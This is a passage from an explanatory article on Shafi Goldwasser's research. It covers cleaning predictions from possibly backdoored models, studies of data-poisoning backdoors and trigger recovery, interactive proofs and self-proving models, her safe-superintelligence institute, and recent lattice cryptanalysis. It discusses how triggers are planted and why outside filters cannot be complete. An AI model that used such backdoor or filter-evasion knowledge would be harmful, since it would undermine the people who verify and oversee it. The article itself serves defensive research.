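The same idea works for a suspect model if the true relationship is close to linear. To get a clean prediction for an input x, the defender picks two random points on a line through x, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The client would have rejected the model if it weren't accurate on most ordinary inputs, so its answers at both points are probably good. If the model gives 10 at distance 2 from x and 14 at distance 4, the straight line through those values gives 6 at x. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. A backdoor at x has no effect, because the defender never uses the model's answer there.

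This also shows why adding noise to the input is a poor defence against a malicious trainer. The noisy copies all lie close to x, and the trainer can corrupt the model's outputs for all inputs in that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy.

For linear relationships, the basic method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables n, but errors grow by a factor of about n. With 100 variables, the theorem guarantees a prediction within a given tolerance only if the suspect model is accurate to a two-thousandth of that tolerance on most inputs. A similar method handles polynomials, with errors that grow much faster. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few variables, the defender can produce an entire clean model. In some of these cases, this is much faster than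 the best known way of training from scratch.

The defender doesn't need access to the weights or to trust the trainer, and can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of samples. The main assumption is that the true labels are close to a function of one of these types, and the theorems also require the inputs to be spread uniformly. The cleaned predictions are then guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. They may still be wrong for a particular person, but the trainer can't have chosen that person.

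No such method can work for every kind of data. When labels have no structure, a defender learns no more from querying a model than from collecting fresh examples, and might as well train a new model. In 2024, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues reached a similar limit for defenders who can read the weights, assuming that obfuscation is possible. Goldwasser and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models, but nobody has shown that loan decisions or photographs fit the classes those results cover.

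### Can defenders find the backdoors people actually plant?

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model to respond to a trigger. In its March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, found that most defences were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. It called protection against suppliers who tamper with models "a critical open problem" and said the randomness in training was one reason verification is difficult. Poisoning is hard to carry out in practice, according to NIST. Real-world cases, such as the manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and mass attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, are much cruder than Snoogle's scheme.

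In October 2026, Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot give an attacker the kind of advantage that a signature key gives. The theorem covers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model then has to learn the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, as the pseudorandom functions of 1986 are, the attacker can't install it.

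Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers. With an easy rule, which depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker was 86 to 94 per cent accurate and the defender 85 to 93 per cent. With a hard rule, which used a secret weight for every position, both were about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. For three poisoning attacks from the research literature, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

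None of this contradicts the 2022 theorems. Snoogle's backdoors enter through direct changes to the model or through its random numbers, and Kaneko states that the result covers neither. The theorem also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and getting these may be the hardest part in practice. Kaneko tried collecting them with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels when the trigger was one or two text strings, but when it was a combination of ten, most attempts failed to recover the rule even with 10,000 examples.

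## What has she proposed since, and why did she co-found an institute for safe superintelligence?

Goldwasser's answer to untrusted models is to require their suppliers to prove things about them. One defence in the backdoor paper was for Snoogle to prove that it had followed the agreed training procedure. In two other papers, she and her co-authors ask for proofs about results instead. The first, from 2020, gives buyers a way to check that a model is about as accurate as it could be. The second, from 2024, requires a model to prove that each of its answers is correct.

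### Checking a model with less data than it takes to train one

Shafer (2026) introduces the problem in an MIT lecture, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, with the example of a buyer who tries a seller's AI model and finds that it is 80 per cent accurate. If the data are noisy, nobody may be able to do better, but if they aren't, a competent seller might have reached 95 per cent. The buyer can measure the model's accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples, but would normally have to train a model to find out what accuracy was possible, which is the work the seller was paid to do.

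Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this into a definition. Let L(h) be the probability that a model h mislabels a random example, and let L(H) be the lowest error that any rule in some class H can achieve. The seller has to convince the buyer, by an interactive proof, that

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. An honest seller nearly always succeeds. A dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, almost never gets the buyer to accept a model that breaks the inequality.

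If some rule in H is perfect, then L(H) = 0 and the buyer only has to measure L(h), which takes about 1/ε² examples however complicated H is. Otherwise, the buyer also needs evidence that L(H) is large, meaning that no rule in H does much better than h.

For simple rules, the seller can supply that evidence. Suppose every rule in H approves loan applicants whose income is above some cutoff, and the seller's model is wrong about 12 per cent of past applicants. The seller points out that 10 per cent of all past applicants earned less than 30,000 and repaid, while another 10 per cent earned more than 50,000 and defaulted. Any cutoff of 30,000 or more rejects the whole first group, and any lower cutoff approves the whole second group. Every rule in H is therefore wrong about at least 10 per cent of applicants, so 12 per cent is close to the best possible. The buyer only has to check the two percentages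 on a sample.

Goldwasser and her co-authors extended this to rules with d separate cutoffs, one for each of d ranges of values. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to d, but the buyer can check one with about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million cutoffs, that is on the order of a thousand examples instead of a million. The buyer tests whether the overall pattern of errors in a sample matches the pattern the seller described, rather than checking d claims one by one. The guarantee is weaker, since the model's error may be up to twice the best possible, plus ε, but learning a rule to this lower standard would still take about d examples.

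Another of their protocols works for a buyer who has only random examples, while the seller can look up the label of any input it chooses. Researchers believe that learning from random examples alone is infeasible for a broad class of functions that includes decision trees. The buyer therefore asks the seller to look up labels, and includes some inputs whose labels the buyer already knows, which exposes a seller who lies.

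The paper also describes a class for which the buyer needs about as many examples as a learner would, so checking does not always save examples. Goldwasser and colleagues published the work at a theory conference in 2021 and suggested that, with similar protocols, checking some scientific studies could take fewer resources than repeating them.

Unlike a proof of honest training, a proof of this kind guards against the possibility that Snoogle followed the agreed procedure exactly but delivered a poor model, because the data were skewed or the training went badly. But the inequality only concerns average error, so Snoogle's backdoored classifier would pass, since it is about as accurate as an honest one. The protocols are also designed for particular classes of rules. *Refereed Learning* (2025) adds that work in this area has mostly dealt with specific learning algorithms, not with evaluating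 an opaque model whose training is unknown.

### A proof with every answer

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) begins with Bob, a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob has read that the model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests, but he can't tell from this whether 42 is right. An explanation in plain English might not help, because a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

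Their remedy is a self-proving model, which gives an answer and then proves it to a verifier. The verifier is a short program that people have written by hand and analysed mathematically. For every question, every wrong answer and every prover, it must satisfy

Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ s,

where s is a small number fixed in advance. The model itself only has to succeed on most questions. If it can't prove an answer, Bob knows not to rely on it.

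This deals with the weakness of average accuracy. A backdoor could still stop a self-proving model from proving its answer to a particular input, but it couldn't make the verifier accept a wrong answer with probability greater than s. The bound holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 48 and 18 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Six divides both numbers, and any number that divides both must also divide −48 + 54, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger. A wrong answer has no such proof. For example, 12 is a sum of whole-number multiples of 48 and 18, but it doesn't divide 18. The number 3 divides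 both, but no such sum equals 3.

An ordinary model gave the right answer 99.8 per cent of the time, without proofs. After training on examples of valid proofs, the model was right 98.8 per cent of the time but proved its answer for only 60.3 per cent of the pairs. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tried its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted, raised this to 78.3 per cent. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples worked better, and the model then proved its answer for 96.0 per cent of the pairs. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy the procedure.

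So even on a simple task, producing a correct answer was much easier than proving it correct. The paper contains a theorem that training on valid proofs succeeds, but the theorem assumes, among other things, that the optimisation problem has no local optima that fall short of the best solution, which is generally false for deep networks. Each task also needed its own model.

The reinforcement-learning half of the method has had more influence. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of this half. They also count systems that write mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean as self-proving models, since a program checks every step.

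All of this requires a verifier, which in turn requires a definition of a correct answer. The greatest common divisor has had one for more than two thousand years, but nobody has a comparable definition of good medical advice or a fair loan decision.

### Alignment and the problem of definition

When Goldwasser turned to alignment, she wanted to use cryptographic tools to stop models from producing bad information, but first she had to define "bad". She told Quanta Magazine, in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), that she didn't know what the usual phrase "aligning with human values" meant, because "human values seem to be a moving target".

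Her objection to that definition doesn't imply that alignment is unimportant. She made the same complaint at Oxford about machine-learning papers that don't define their goals. Her own work on the subject has so far shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, a content filter with less computing power than the model it guards cannot be complete. Greg Gluch, one of her co-authors, concluded that nobody can align language models purely from outside, without understanding how they work inside.

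A cryptographer would take a result like this as a reason to change the problem. If an outside filter cannot give a guarantee, the guarantee has to come from how the system itself is built. The institute she co-founded takes this approach.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

Goldwasser founded the institute, known as RESI, in August 2026 with Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher in AI safety and ethics who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. RESI aims to make superintelligence "safe by design", which it defines as specifying safety properties in advance and achieving them with mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment.

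The founders think AI safety is still at a stage their own field, cryptography, has left behind, when people repeatedly broke and patched encryption schemes. That cycle ended when researchers defined security and invented methods that met the definitions under explicit assumptions. They see a similar change in aviation, where engineers flew aircraft, fixed what went wrong and flew again until they could model turbulence well enough to design for it. They consider testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) crucial for finding failures, but say that neither can rule out a whole class of failures. The black-box backdoor theorem is an extreme example, because no efficient testing from outside would reveal the backdoor.

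The founders also argue that the work is urgent, because safety mechanisms become harder to add as AI becomes embedded in medicine, finance and defence. They believe that the basic architecture of superintelligent systems is being settled now.

RESI plans to work through groups, each with its own leaders. Possible subjects include verification and delegation, modular architectures, incentives and strategic behaviour, cryptographic mechanisms, and legal mechanisms for superintelligence. The first subject continues Goldwasser's work on proofs. The list does not include privacy or robustness, two of her regular aims, by name. The institute intends to recruit economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, share ideas early, and use AI agents throughout its research, from suggesting ideas to checking proofs.

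In September 2026 RESI had not yet settled the groups' topics and leaders, so its website described plans more than results. It accepts donations through the Edward Charles Foundation, which hosts it. Its donation page lists two individual donors but no amounts.

### Does the analogy with cryptography hold?

Few reactions to the institute had been published by early December 2026. Most of the relevant criticism comes from people writing about cryptography or AI safety in general.

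It is unclear whether anyone can define safety as precisely as secrecy. The 1984 definition of secrecy required that an adversary could work out no more about a message with the ciphertext than without it. It worked because nobody had to specify which facts about the message were sensitive. Goldwasser and her colleagues used a similar comparison to define backdoor removal. Both definitions need a trustworthy baseline, such as an adversary who hasn't seen the ciphertext or a model that nobody has tampered with. It isn't clear what the baseline would be for a superintelligent system, since one that nobody has tampered with could still be dangerous.

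RESI replies that researchers can start building before they have the final definition. Work on a protocol can suggest what the definition should be, and if researchers prove that a goal is unreachable, they can restate it. This happened in cryptography, which is a reason to try but doesn't show that a suitable definition exists. The institute also answers the objection that nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. It points out that cryptographers made progress by asking what any cipher could or couldn't do, not just by studying the ciphers of their time.

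Even a good definition covers only part of what users want. The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued since 2000 that cryptography is badly suited to the main problems of network security, such as viruses, identity theft and break-ins. He made that case in a 2010 column, which he revisited in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026). He wasn't discussing RESI, but his point applies to encryption, its favourite example. Encryption became extremely hard to break, but computer networks remained insecure because attackers could go around it.

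Some guarantees are easy to extend to combined systems. If a verifier wrongly accepts an answer with probability at most one in a million, the chance of any mistake in a thousand answers is at most one in a thousand. Other guarantees fail in combination. Adding a secret random number to a salary can hide it perfectly, but if an employer hides two salaries with the same number, anyone can subtract one result from the other and learn the difference. An AI agent's plan may also be harmful even if every calculation behind it is provably correct.

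RESI treats composition as an open research question and plans to study whether guarantees survive in larger systems of models, tools, people and institutions. The analogy with cryptography may be weakest here, because cryptographers usually specify exactly which messages pass between the parts of a protocol, and people and institutions follow no such specification.

Speed is another consideration. Eight years passed between Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper and the published version of *Probabilistic Encryption*, and another four before the first signature scheme with a rigorous proof. Rivest and two colleagues proposed fully homomorphic encryption in 1978, but nobody knew how to do it until Craig Gentry found a method in 2009.

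Asked whether its approach is fast enough, RESI answers that "it has to be". It expects AI tools to accelerate the work and says that partial results can improve current systems in the meantime. Resolution, another nonprofit, is making a similar bet on theory and automation because it thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and it admits that all of its bets could fail. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, instead argued in an interview with Tom Reed that because time is short, governments should slow the race now.

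There is good evidence that AI can speed up theory. FAI's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But that problem was already precisely stated. RESI has to find the right statements first, and AI's success at proving theorems is weaker evidence that it can help find them. The same tools also speed up development of the systems RESI wants to make safe.

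Finally, AI companies would have to adopt whatever the institute invents. RESI says that safety concerns already delay the release of frontier models, so a company would gain from a method that provides more assurance without making its model less useful. This is plausible if the method takes few resources, but less so if it takes as many as the proof of honest training in the backdoor paper.

### What happens when an assumption weakens

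In November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results, discovered with AI, that tested the assumptions behind cryptography's guarantees. The results concern the lattice problems on which much of the newest encryption relies. Governments are adopting lattice schemes because a large quantum computer could break the older ones.

The results differ for structured and unstructured lattices. A structured lattice has an algebraic pattern, so a short description can generate the whole grid. This makes encryption faster and keys smaller, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern in certain structured lattices. It found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems with unstructured lattices, and no better attack on either kind using ordinary computers. Some of the other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices,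 according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks before.

The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, a running time of n raised to the power log₂ n is 2¹⁰⁰ steps at n = 1,024, and doubling n raises it only to 2¹²¹, whereas doubling n squares a running time of 2ⁿ. Larger keys would therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed. At the key sizes in current US standards, however, the new algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical.

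Like a security proof, an attack that works for sufficiently long keys may have little bearing on the keys people use. CIRG expects researchers to improve this attack soon, and considers it an open question whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break.

If someone finds a fast way to solve the problem behind a security proof, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees security. FAI points out that even the basic security of public-key encryption is unproven, so cryptographers cannot rule out such a discovery.

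The damage depends on which assumption each result uses. The November findings affect neither the black-box backdoors, which need only one-way functions, nor the lattice-based white-box backdoor, which relies on a problem connected with unstructured lattices. Self-proving models are safer still, because their verifier's guarantee requires no hardness assumption. Practical homomorphic encryption is more exposed, since it generally uses structured lattices.

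Goldwasser responded in Fortune on 4 December with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She wrote that, on the evidence so far, the mathematical foundations of digital security were not crumbling. She stressed that the attack would need a quantum computer and astronomical resources, and that it did not affect unstructured lattices. CIRG's assessment supports both points. The article disclosed her role at Duality, which gives her a commercial interest in people trusting these schemes.

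She argues more broadly that confidence in a scheme should come from its surviving scrutiny and changing in response to it. On this view, a new attack is useful because it shows which assumptions to avoid and how large keys should be, and AI can help find attacks and stronger assumptions. In line with this view, CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly.

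A bank can switch to another cipher while the old one is still secure, but such a timely replacement is harder to count on for the superintelligent systems RESI is concerned with. If the safety of such a system relied on an assumption that the system itself could overturn, its operators might get no warning. Guarantees like those of the self-proving models would avoid this danger because they hold against any amount of computing power, but so far they exist only for tasks with a precise definition of success.

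Goldwasser also addressed a second set of AI discoveries, which companies had disclosed privately and which affect some cryptographic systems now in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged that the move to post-quantum encryption for national security systems accelerate immediately, although the authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat. Goldwasser supported closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and said researchers should disclose dangerous findings responsibly. She opposed slowing the research, because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of laboratories.
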